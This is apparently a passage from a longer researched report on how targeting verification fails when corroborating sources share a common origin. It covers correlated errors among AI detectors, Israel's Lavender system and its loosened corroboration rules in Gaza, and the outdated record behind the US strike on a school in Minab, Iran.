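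### Pictures and shared definitions

Models that interpret pictures show the same pattern, and their design affects how often they are wrong together. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested object detectors on pictures from a driving simulator. Two detectors from the YOLO family were both wrong on roughly 15 per cent of objects. Two detectors with different designs were both wrong on only 7 per cent, although one of them had performed worst of the five models first tested individually.

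They also gave one detector a second camera, mounted 30 centimetres from the first. The detector failed on 19 per cent of objects with the first camera, and failed with both cameras on about 16 per cent. When the researchers replaced the second camera with a second detector of a different design, both detectors failed on 10 per cent. The comparison favours the second detector somewhat, because the researchers scored everything against what was visible to the first camera. Still, a second camera that close captures almost the same scene, like the two cameras on the drone above the warehouse.

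None of this helps if both models rely on the same wrong definition. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes such a case. Rovai's software compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit. It calculated each result in two ways, using different programming tools, and would report success only if the two agreed. They agreed on all seven results, but three were wrong. Both methods found 932 objects that one catalogue listed as in orbit and the other as gone, while the best later count was 220. Both had used the same file to interpret one catalogue's status codes. That file counted a spacecraft as still in orbit even if its record had ended when it docked with another craft.

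Rovai then showed the faulty code to three AI models from one company and asked them, in various wordings, for a second way to calculate the figure. Of 75 attempts, 72 produced 932 again. He included the catalogue's definitions of the codes in 30 requests, and 29 of those still produced 932. The models wrote new code and sometimes cited the definitions, but repeated the original comparison. Rovai concludes that an independent check needs different inputs, and that asking for independence is not enough.

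### How far the research applies to military data

None of these experiments used real intelligence files, so their percentages do not apply directly to a targeting system. An optical detector and a radar detector use different physical effects, so they may share fewer errors than two language models do. Two models may share more errors if an enemy has built decoys to deceive both.

The general finding probably applies to armies too, because its causes are also present there. Some cases are hard for everyone. If two companies train their detectors on pictures that the same analysts labelled, both detectors can learn those analysts' mistakes. A database that calls a school a barracks would mislead models of any design, just as Rovai's shared file misled both of his calculations.

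An army could use its own past files to measure how correlated two detectors' errors are, but an average might be misleading. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes a pattern in which a set of models appears more independent in use than it did in testing, while wrong majorities become more common within one vulnerable group of cases. Two detectors might make unrelated mistakes about most buildings but the same mistake about schools with high walls. To detect this, the army would have to test them separately on schools, clinics and homes.

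### Maven's second look at the evidence

Palantir added a review function to the Maven Smart System after American missiles destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. An uncorrected record still classified the site as military. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, the function re-examines the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it, and is also meant to "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review may have missed". This description comes from one unnamed person familiar with the matter.

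An AI system can catch contradictions within the data it is connected to. Maven merges more than 150 data inputs, and one may list a school at the coordinates where another lists a barracks. A file may give two positions for the same building, or describe a single compound where a recent picture shows a dividing wall. An analyst with a few minutes could easily miss any of these, but software can check every file for all of them.

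The reviewer cannot find a contradiction if every connected system has copied the same outdated record, because the entries will match. It also cannot use a correction stored in a system it isn't connected to. An analyst had reportedly noted changes at the Minab site in 2019, in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database. Rovai's catalogues had a similar gap, because his software had never read the public file that would have settled the matter. The reviewer could still warn that a record was old if merging had preserved the date. If it examined new satellite pictures itself, it would be acting as a detector and could add a source. The public description doesn't specify whether it does either.

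Suppose that 100 targets have passed a two-source check, but only 81 are valid. Of the 19 invalid targets, eight have contradictions in the connected data, and 11 rest on outdated records that every system shares. A tool that found every contradiction would remove the eight and raise the share of valid targets from 81 to 88 per cent, but the other 11 would pass its review and stay on the list.

The same unnamed person said the function had already caught some anomalies. Outsiders can't judge how well it works without knowing how many files it reviewed, how many errors it missed and how many false alarms it raised. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", so the military still needs someone whose job is to correct the records.

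### The case for AI checking

The best argument for AI checking is that it can find independent evidence in material that analysts don't have time to search by hand for each target. Palantir engineers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that much of the information about civilians is in news reports, aid workers' documents, videos and social media posts. Palantir has demonstrated software that searches such material and lets a targeting officer confirm or reject what it finds. If it found an aid worker's report of a clinic inside the warehouse, the file would gain the aid worker as a new source. The demonstration did not show how often the software finds such reports or misreads them.

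AI's speed can also free up time for corroboration. A former Israeli officer said image-recognition tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. Commanders could use the time saved to trace sources or to find more targets.

Software can also apply the same tests to the last of 2,000 files as to the first, even though a human reviewer would be exhausted by then. But a blind spot in the software affects all 2,000 files.

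People and models also make different mistakes, at least with images. *LAION-C* (2025) measured how consistently they got the same images right and wrong, and found values between 0.15 and 0.45. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that people's mistakes were more like other people's than like almost any model's. A person and a model may therefore be a better pair than two people or two models, if the person records an answer before seeing the model's.

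An AI reviewer's objections are more useful than its approval. An analyst can check a specific objection, such as that a school has the same coordinates as the target, even if the software and the database share assumptions. When the software raises no objection, the file may be sound, or the software and the database may share an error. The main drawback of acting on objections is false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 2,000 sound files, analysts would have 100 to check again.

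## What happened to Israel's two-source rule after October 2023?

Israel reportedly loosened one of its corroboration requirements when the war in Gaza began. Two people told The Washington Post for its December 2024 investigation that analysts had needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a prediction from Lavender, a system that deals with people rather than buildings, but then needed only one. Others told the paper that some attacks had no corroboration, or only a check that the target was male.

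This requirement differed slightly from the target-bank rule, which called for two independent sources, because two "pieces" of intelligence could both come from one informant. "Human-derived" is also unclear, since it might mean information from human sources or anything that a person rather than software had worked out, such as an analyst's reading of an intercepted call. A change in how analysts validated names also does not show what happened to the older rule for tunnels and apartment floors.

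### What the two tools do

Habsora points analysts to buildings and other sites. The IDF says it first used the system operationally in 2021, during an earlier round of fighting in Gaza. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the Washington Post's findings, describes image recognition that could detect tiny changes in years of satellite footage, a possible sign that Hamas had buried a rocket launcher or dug a tunnel under farmland. An analyst can check such a suggestion by looking at the images, but it is much harder to see whether someone belongs to an armed group.

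+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described Lavender as software that assessed whether people belonged to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It learned the characteristics of known members, looked for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100. Officers chose the rating above which a person became a potential target.

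The IDF told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one.

These descriptions of Lavender are closer than they look, because a database can store a score that other software has calculated. The denial about prediction is harder to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to people on lists of known militants. He said the army had used it in May 2021, and that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. He stressed that people made the final decisions. The passages +972 quotes do not name Lavender, so he may have meant another tool. But by his account, the army had at least one system of the kind its spokesman later denied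 using.

### Why a second piece became hard to find

Before the war, according to +972's sources, the army bombed a person at home only if he was a senior commander, and it had a few dozen such targets. Staff could cross-check the evidence of each man's rank, find his address and phone, and establish when he was home. After 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target who could be bombed at home. "We didn't know who the junior operatives were," said a senior officer whom the magazine calls B., explaining that Israel had not routinely tracked them.

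The army may have had no second piece of intelligence on many of these men. It was also expanding its list from people it knew well to people it hardly knew, which makes mistakes more likely even if the rule stays the same.

Attacks also became easier to approve. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) recounts an investigation based on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The investigation traced the change to an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October, which let mid-ranking officers authorise attacks on low-ranking fighters even at the risk of killing up to 20 civilians. The military acknowledges numerical thresholds for expected civilian harm, but says they determined how senior the approving officer had to be. The order is better documented than the change in corroboration, but it concerned who could approve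 an attack and at what risk to civilians, so it could have coexisted with a strict rule on sources.

### From checking each name to checking a sample

According to +972's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, about two weeks into the war. They found Lavender 90 per cent accurate in identifying an affiliation with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists of junior suspects without asking why it had chosen someone or reading the underlying intelligence.

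What remained, in this account, was a check that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and handled dozens a day. Telling a male voice from a female one did not take long. An examination of the expected civilian harm followed, so the 20 seconds covered the decision that this was the right person and not the whole approval. The figure is one officer's description of his own work. (What a reviewer can achieve in so little time is a separate question.)

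Checking a sample of names before approving the whole list shows roughly how many are wrong but not which ones. A corroboration rule requires a check on each name, and the officers who gave it up knew they were changing the standard. One told +972 that "you know that statistically it's fine" even without knowing whether the machine was right about a person.

B. defended the approach, saying that everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a fair reason to let software propose the names, but a much weaker one for skipping the check afterwards, because having to find an independent report also stops a grieving analyst from simply acting on his anger. Another officer argued that a junior militant was not worth the time, and that the software's margin of error had to be accepted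 in war.

Checking that a target was male could not catch the errors these officers considered typical. Lavender sometimes flagged militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, people using a phone that had once belonged to one, and police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants. B. said most mistakes came from phones that had changed hands. The check would catch the error if a militant had given his phone to his wife, because her voice would reveal it, but not if he had given it to his brother.

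A second intercept from the same phone would have counted as another piece of intelligence, but it could not have saved the brother the way a single report from someone who knew him could have.

### What "90 per cent" could mean

Many readers have multiplied 37,000 by 10 per cent and concluded that Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. Andersin is more cautious in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, writing that thousands of civilians may have been misidentified. She also gives the number of recommendations as "at least" 37,000, but +972 reported that figure as the maximum, quoting B. as saying that the system produced 37,000 potential targets "at its peak" and that the number kept changing.

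The inference depends on what the 90 per cent measured. The table assumes a list of 37,000 names, a population of 2.3 million and, for the sake of argument, 30,000 real militants. (The IDF says only that Hamas has tens of thousands.)

| What the 90 per cent might be | People wrongly on the list |
|---|---|
| The share of listed people who were militants | 3,700 |
| The share of militants whom the software listed | 10,000 |
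| The share of the whole population that it classified correctly | No possible answer, since this implies 230,000 errors and a list of this size allows at most 67,000 |

In the second case, the software finds 27,000 of the 30,000 militants, so the other 10,000 names on the list must be wrong. Developers can measure the share of militants it finds fairly easily if they have confirmed militants to test against. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their study of Lavender, say that it used positive-unlabelled learning, in which software learns from confirmed examples of one group and from many people whose status is unknown. Without confirmed civilians to test against, it is hard to measure how often the software flags civilians. Andersin instead describes ordinary training on labelled data. Neither account comes from someone who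 has said they worked on the system.

The procedure +972 describes is a check of people Lavender had already selected, so it fits the first row. Even so, 3,700 is not a count of errors, for several reasons.

Sampling error is the smallest of these problems. If the sample had 300 names, the usual margin of error would put the number of wrong names on a list of 37,000 between about 2,400 and 5,000.

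The threshold matters more because, according to B., officers attacked people with lower ratings on days without enough targets. Suppose the sample came from a strict list of 20,000 people, of whom 90 per cent were militants, and the army later added 17,000 people with lower ratings, of whom only 60 per cent were militants. The longer list would have 8,800 wrong names, and its accuracy would be 76 per cent. If staff instead drew the sample when the threshold was at its lowest, the sample could understate the list's accuracy.

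The definition of a militant may also have shifted. The sample tested for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed police and civil servants. B. took the 10 per cent to be people outside Hamas's military wing, which is only part of the organisation. Someone who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. A checker using the same loose definition would have counted a rescue worker as a correct identification.

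It is also unclear what evidence the checkers used. If they had informants or captured membership lists that were not in the software's data, their check was an independent test. If they reread the same phone records, they could have repeated the software's mistakes, and the 90 per cent would partly measure how often their judgements matched its output.

Finally, the 90 per cent gives neither the number of people killed by mistake nor an upper limit on it, because it describes names on a list rather than attacks. Some of the people listed were never attacked. Others may have been real militants whose homes the army bombed while they were out, since +972's sources said officers did not always verify in real time that the man was inside. A strike on a wrong address can also kill people when the name is correct.

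### What the lost corroboration was worth

The reported changes differ greatly in their likely effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the figure of 3,700 wrong names is correct and that each piece of human-derived intelligence, like the independent sources in the earlier example, supports 90 per cent of the valid names and 10 per cent of the wrong ones.

| Pieces required | Wrong names left | Militants left |
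|---|---|---|
| Two | 37 | about 27,000 |
| One | 370 | about 30,000 |
| None | 3,700 | 33,300 |

Reducing the requirement from two pieces of corroboration to one leaves 333 more wrong names and about 3,000 more militants on the list. Reducing it from one to none leaves another 3,330 wrong names and a similar number of additional militants. The reported attacks without corroboration are therefore a more serious change than the cut from two pieces to one, although the claim about that cut is more precise and easier to quote.

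Both versions of the rule would work less well if the pieces of information came from data that had already raised the person's score. An analyst who searched the same files for something suspicious would usually find it, so even a strict two-piece rule might have removed few of the people wrongly flagged. Estimating how much protection Gaza's civilians lost would require knowing what analysts accepted as a "piece" before the war.

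Commanders would have had trouble noticing the change, because the merged reports they received did not separate the software's findings from people's.

### What the military says

The IDF denies that software selects people as targets and that officers merely rubber-stamp its choices. Its Intelligence Directorate has a standard operating procedure that binds all intelligence officers and is part of their training. A trained and authorised human analyst must identify every target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's work. A person can be a target only if they are a member of an organised armed group or are taking a direct part in hostilities.

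After a target is identified, officers from other professions add their assessments, and an operational commander decides whether to attack. The commander must weigh the expected military advantage against the expected civilian harm for each strike individually. The IDF says that its procedures do not permit strikes by category, which contradicts the officers who told +972 that a fixed number of civilian deaths was allowed for every junior suspect.

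The military adds that neither tool may be the sole basis for a target, no matter how accurate the tool is. It says that a person's presence in Lavender is not enough to identify him as a terrorist, that the database is not a list of people approved for attack, and that staff regularly update it and verify its data. In a statement to The Washington Post that Ynet reproduces, the IDF argued that compiling information more effectively makes the process more accurate, and that the tools had, "if anything", reduced civilian harm.

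This reply is substantial, but it does not specify how many sources are required. An analyst who had Lavender's rating and one supporting report would not be relying on the tool alone, so the published procedure is compatible with the one-piece requirement that the Washington Post's sources described, and also with a higher one.

The two-source rule does not allow an attack with no corroboration, or one checked only by listening for a man's voice. If the accounts of such attacks are true, officers broke the procedure, someone with authority suspended it, or the written procedure was different at the time. The IDF first published its explanation in June 2024, eight months after the war began. The explanation refers to the regulations "in force" and says that the army updates the procedure as needed, so it does not establish which version applied in October 2023.

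In its reply to The Guardian, the IDF said that its legal practice and policy on who is a lawful target "did not change during the course of the war". This does not rule out a change to the two-source rule, because an army can keep its definition of a fighter while lowering the amount of evidence it needs that a particular man is one.

### What later witnesses add

The largest new body of testimony is the documentary *NAZA*, which premiered in Venice in September 2026. Its title abbreviates the Hebrew term for collateral damage. Twenty-four Israeli soldiers and intelligence staff speak in it, with their faces and voices altered. According to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026), they describe widespread use of AI to gather intelligence about potential targets, much of it faulty.

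The film is weaker confirmation of the 2024 reports than its 24 witnesses suggest. Yuval Abraham, who directed it with Rachel Szor, also reported the Lavender story for +972. Some of his six original sources may be among the 24, in which case the film partly repeats their accounts. The witnesses also discuss different subjects. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out that one describes software for identifying Hamas members and another describes soldiers burning homes. The claim that commanders accepted 500 expected civilian deaths for one target comes from a single interviewee, and the military denies it.

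The film-makers say they checked testimony against classified documents and interviewed more than 100 people familiar with the systems. The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza* quotes the military's reply that nobody can verify who the witnesses are or whether they served. JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians* summarises a longer rebuttal, in which the military said the witnesses usually knew only the "limited, initial stages" dealing with intelligence. The film-makers answer that some of their sources took part in final authorisations.

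The military's objection about stages has little force on the question of corroboration, because analysts look for a second source in those initial stages. A witness who was never present when commanders approved attacks may be a poor guide to how they weighed civilian deaths, but could still know how many reports a name needed before it went up the chain of command.

In October 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published accounts from four other anonymous veterans. A different reporter gathered them for a different paper, so they are more likely to be independent of +972's accounts, but outsiders can't rule out an overlap because the sources are anonymous. According to tio.ch's *Dopo il 7 ottobre allentate le regole sugli attacchi ai civili*, a Swiss summary in Italian, Haaretz reported looser criteria for classing a person as a terrorist. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* quotes a veteran who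 said that reservists with no intelligence background sat in the Targeting Directorate looking for minor targets, and that they marked anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook or identified himself there as Hamas.

A Facebook post is only one source, and it may show that a man sympathizes with Hamas or works for its government without showing that he fights. The veteran said that only some of the people marked this way were fighters. His account supports the general picture that the standard of proof fell, but he does not say how many sources were required before or after the change.

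### How far the accounts can be reconciled

Both sides agree that Lavender exists, that it cross-references intelligence about people, and that a human was involved before any attack. They disagree about whether it made predictions and what the human did. The military has repeatedly denied that AI selects targets on its own, but that denial is largely compatible with B.'s account, in which a person approved every name and felt that he had added nothing.

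The press accounts also disagree about how much intelligence was still required. The Washington Post's two sources said one piece, while +972's said none for junior suspects. The requirement could have fallen from two to one in the first days and then to none after the sample check. But one of +972's officers said mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it was ending just as the army gave its sweeping approval. Another said tens of thousands of names entered the tracking systems some weeks later, when ground troops went in. The two officers may have worked in different units. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that targeting procedures are believed to have differed between sectors and commanders.

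Some of +972's sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped generating junior targets in bulk, partly because of American pressure and partly because most homes were in ruins and their owners had fled. That would have reduced the demand for quick validation, but it does not show that anyone restored the requirement for a second piece of intelligence.

Corroboration for low-ranking suspects probably became much weaker in the first weeks of the war. Several reporters heard versions of this from people in intelligence roles, and it fits the documented order that widened the range of targets. The reported drop from two pieces of information to one is less certain, because it comes from two people in one newspaper, and a reader cannot tell whether both saw the instruction or one heard about it from the other.

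*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) observes that outsiders know Lavender mainly through journalists' interviews with Israeli analysts. The military holds the evidence that would settle most of the dispute: the procedure as it stood in October 2023, the results of the sample check and the files behind individual attacks. Witnesses have little reason to come forward by name, since Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has demanded the prosecution of those who spoke in the film.

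## How did verification fail before the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, US missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab. American targeting records still listed the school as a military site. The mistakes that Israeli officers described in Gaza often came from things that change quickly, such as who is carrying a phone, but buildings change slowly and satellites can photograph them for years.

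The missiles struck between 10.30 and 11.30 on a Saturday morning, when Iranian schools are open. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) quotes the report of a UN fact-finding mission, which found that two munitions hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school a short time apart. The first struck the lower floor and the second the upper floor, where children had moved. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile fired from ships and submarines.

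The missiles apparently hit what the planners had aimed at. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, adds that some impacts visible in satellite images were in the middle of buildings. The error was therefore in identifying the building's function rather than its location.

### How many people died

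Published death tolls range from just over 150 to more than 180. The most detailed comes from the general prosecutor in Minab, who announced a toll of 156 in early April: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, a pregnant teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Bloomberg puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

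Iranian state media gave a higher figure, but outlets disagree on what it was. An Associated Press story in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, reports 168 dead in all. Straight Arrow News, an American outlet, reports at least 168 children and 14 teachers dead, so someone may have mistaken a total for a count of children. Kumar, of Human Rights Watch, gives at least 175 dead.

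Amnesty International and the UN mission have both used the figure of 156 dead, but their use of it does not independently confirm it. In March, Amnesty said in *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) that it could not independently corroborate the number of dead. Reuters attributes the mission's figures to Iranian officials. Human Rights Watch made a partial check by matching some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets.

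### How the record went out of date

The school building once stood inside a military compound. The neighboring base belongs to a naval missile brigade of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. The brigade helps defend the southern coast. Satellite pictures from 2013 show the school and the base as one compound, according to Straight Arrow News. An analyst at that time could reasonably have classified the whole site as a Guard facility.

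Accounts differ slightly on when a wall separated the two. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* dates it to mid-2015 at the latest, while Human Rights Watch places its construction between February and September 2016. Bloomberg's analysis found that the walls and entrances were finished by 2017. Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran school attack as a war crime* (2026) also describes a new street entrance with no security post and the 2016 removal of two watchtowers less than 50 metres from the school. By August 2017 the courtyard had a marked football pitch, and a 2018 picture shows brightly painted walls and play markings. Even counting from 2018, the building had looked like a school from above for more than seven years before the strike.

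At least one American analyst noticed and, in 2019, wrote the note mentioned earlier, but in a system that was not linked to the main intelligence database. The note's exact wording is not public, so it might have identified a school or only described new walls. Either way, the official record did not change. Something similar happened in 2002, when American officials warned that an Iraqi source was a fabricator but did not attach the warning to his report.

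According to Straight Arrow News's summary of a July 2026 CNN investigation, two databases held the older intelligence. The Modernized Integrated Database is the Pentagon's old store of targeting information, and the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System is an AI-powered platform that will eventually replace it. Replacing a database does not correct its entries, and if staff copy an old classification into the new system, it may look more current than it is.

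Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) draws on New York Times reporting that US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the American campaign, took the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. When that agency's data are old, intelligence officers are expected to consult the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery, before a strike. This resembles a corroboration rule, but it depends on someone noticing that the data are old and having time to check them.

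### From the database to the first-day list

Much of what is known about the next steps comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who spoke to Bloomberg for an investigation that the Los Angeles Times also published. Shortly before the war, planners sought strikes that might paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list. The uncorrected Minab entry went into Maven with other potential targets and came out among those recommended for the first day.

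The administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, and when US and Israeli forces attacked, more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes. But the work included judging how well each target served the operation's aims, so the time it took does not show how long anyone spent checking what the Minab building was.

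The officials said that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies. It is unclear why they expected this. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

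If so, staff may have treated the absence of a warning as evidence that the data were current, even though nobody had set up the software to check. People have less reason to look at the date if they believe a machine has already looked for old data. Similarly, at Kunduz, the pilots and the controller on the ground each assumed the other knew more.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. It has since added the review function described earlier, which shows that such checks were possible but not that Maven malfunctioned in February. The software may have done what the contract required and still contributed to the mistake, if it presented an old classification as part of a coherent, up-to-date picture and staff stopped examining the underlying entry.

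The public evidence does not establish how much of the recommendation came from AI. Maven is a whole platform, and a planner can use it to sort a list without any model proposing a target. Amnesty International UK's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* notes that Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, confirmed on 11 March that his forces were using advanced AI tools to process large amounts of data. He was describing the campaign in general and did not address this building specifically.

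### The missing civilian-harm review

The officials told Bloomberg that no member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff reviewed the site. The Biden administration had expanded this work after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of it, cutting several teams by roughly 90 per cent to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that officials later refilled a few positions to help with the Iran campaign.

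The cuts were part of the reason, but officials also decided not to involve the remaining staff in planning and operations. The staff's review had become routine in recent years but was not mandatory. It would have included mapping the civilian environment, assessing whether civilians were present and suggesting less risky ways to strike.

The officials did not know whether such a review would have caught the error. It had a better chance than rereading the target file, because a person who maps schools and clinics around a base starts from a different question and often uses different data. But one person could not have properly examined more than 1,000 targets, and even the original team of ten would have had over 100 each. To be useful, the team would have had to start well before the final days of February, or focus on the oldest records and the targets closest to homes.

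### The warnings that commanders reportedly overrode

CNN reported, according to Straight Arrow News, that the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some records on Iranian targets were out of date and needed review. Three sources familiar with the decisions said senior commanders approved strikes on some of those targets anyway. Two said the commanders did so for "expediency" while the military rushed to build its target lists, and that the decision directly contributed to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied this.

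This is hard to reconcile with staff expectations that Maven would flag stale data. Perhaps the warnings were in the databases but did not appear in Maven, or perhaps commanders saw them and junior staff did not. The difference matters for deciding who was at fault, because staff who saw no warning may have wrongly assumed that a record was current, while commanders who saw one knew that it might be out of date.

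A warning about an old record means only that the site may have changed, not that it now contains a school. If hundreds of the first-day targets carried the same warning, commanders may have come to see it as a routine nuisance, but no published figure shows how many targets carried it. The argument for postponing a strike is stronger for a flagged building than for a flagged missile launcher, because only the launcher could move during the delay. Planners who wanted to paralyse the Guard's navy at once would have answered that the people and equipment inside the building could be gone by the next day.

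### Several indications with one origin

No report found so far says that a formal two-source rule applied to the Minab target. Nobody has published the target file, so it is not known how many sources anyone counted. Applying the test of independence to this case is therefore analysis, not a finding of the Pentagon's inquiry.

Three things seemed to support the target: the database entry, outdated imagery and a recommendation that came out of Maven.

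| Apparent support | What it probably depended on | What it would have taken to reveal the school |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry | The site's use before the wall | Someone updating the entry |
| Outdated imagery | The site's appearance at about the same time | A picture taken after the changes |
| Recommendation from Maven | The classification in the entry | Newer data, and a check that used them |

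The entry, the picture and Maven's recommendation did not corroborate one another if all three rested on the same outdated classification. If the picture was from 2013, it would show a building inside a military compound whether or not the building later became a school. Its likelihood ratio for the claim that the site was still military in 2026 would then be 1, meaning it is no evidence either way. The recommendation also adds no evidence if Maven took the classification from the entry. This would be a common-cause error, like the one behind the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

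The school could therefore have been approved as a target even under a plain two-source rule. An analyst could have listed the database entry as one source and the old picture as another, and an auditor who only counted sources would have found nothing wrong. To prevent this, the rule would have needed to require that each source be recent and support the claim about the building's current use.

Suppose a list of 1,000 buildings includes ten that have become civilian since anyone last looked. Analysts who check the list against old pictures will remove none of the ten. If they use new pictures that reveal nine out of ten such changes, they will remove nine. If the new pictures also raise false doubts about 5 per cent of the other 990 buildings, analysts will have to re-examine about 50 valid targets, which is a modest amount of extra work.

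The UN mission found that the US had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The accounts from Bloomberg and CNN centre instead on an old facility record. The intelligence, if it existed, may well have had a separate origin from that record. But it concerned the commander's presence, not the building's use, and "the site" could have meant the base next door.

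### What could have exposed the error

The most obvious remedy was a recent satellite picture. It would have shown the wall, the street entrance and the painted courtyard, all of which journalists could see in commercial images. An analyst who did not know how the database classified the building should have examined the picture, because someone who expected a barracks might have assumed the football pitch was for soldiers to exercise on.

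The school's online presence was a second source. Its website had photographs of girls in uniform. The Business Standard found the school's address listed as "Resalat Blvd, Alley No. 9, behind Asef Brigade". A local business directory showed a photograph of the alley with a sign for a girls' school. Because the address included the brigade's name, an analyst researching the base might have found the school without already knowing it existed. This information came from people who used or knew the building, so an error in an American database could not have affected it.

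Journalists had the benefit of hindsight, since they were examining one building that they already knew was a school, while Centcom had more than 1,000 targets. But a ten-minute search for each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, which 21 people could finish in one eight-hour day. The military could also have done these searches months earlier, since the school had been visible for years.

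A school website alone would not prove that the target was civilian, because Iran could, in principle, set up a fake one to protect a base. But it would create doubt, and under the rule on schools discussed earlier, an attacker in doubt must presume that a school is not being used for military action. A new picture could then have settled the question, especially if it showed children in the yard on a weekday morning.

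The United States already had the 2019 note, which would have been the easiest to use. Connecting the two systems would have helped only if the software attached the note to the correct building and someone had to address it before approving the target. Kumar also asks whether the school was on a no-strike list and, if so, why nobody checked the list. If the military had built that list from the same old records, the school's absence from it would not have been evidence that the building was safe to strike.

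The final check before the attack was also weaker than in an ordinary air strike. A crew that launches a Tomahawk from a ship cannot see from above that something seems wrong, as the pilots did at Kunduz and Djakovica, so almost all the checking has to be done before launch. A drone or satellite could have watched the site that morning, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether one did.

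### The UN mission's finding and the American response

In a report published on 17 September 2026, the UN mission found that American forces had not taken every feasible step to check whether the building was a lawful target. It judged that the US had gone beyond negligence and acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It also found no evidence that anyone used the school for military purposes.

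The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. For the full report, which also covers Iran's repression of protests, the mission interviewed 73 people and examined satellite images, videos, photographs, munitions and official Iranian statements. This evidence can show what the building looked like and where the missiles landed, but it is weaker evidence of what American commanders knew. The warnings CNN described would be far more important for establishing that.

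More than 100 US-based experts in international law concluded in April that the strike probably broke the law, and that it could also be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. It is disputed whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Kumar cites international judges who accepted that it is, but says the American military generally requires an intentional act. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, poor military judgement, including mistakes that kill civilians, does not by itself violate the duty to take precautions.

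Boothby (2026) argues in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that placing the school so close to a military compound appears to be a clear breach of Iran's own duties. Boothby also cites the more than 15,000 targets that the US and Israel had struck by late March, and praises their efforts to limit civilian deaths. Iran is partly to blame for the danger, but that does not excuse a failure to check, because old records are most likely to misidentify buildings where a school sits beside a base. A low number of known mistakes among 15,000 targets is also weak evidence of how many other targets commanders approved using outdated records.

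The White House rejected the UN report. Spokeswoman Anna Kelly said the Human Rights Council, which appointed the mission, had been "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, and the Pentagon declined to comment. None of the three, as reported, addressed how American forces had verified the target.

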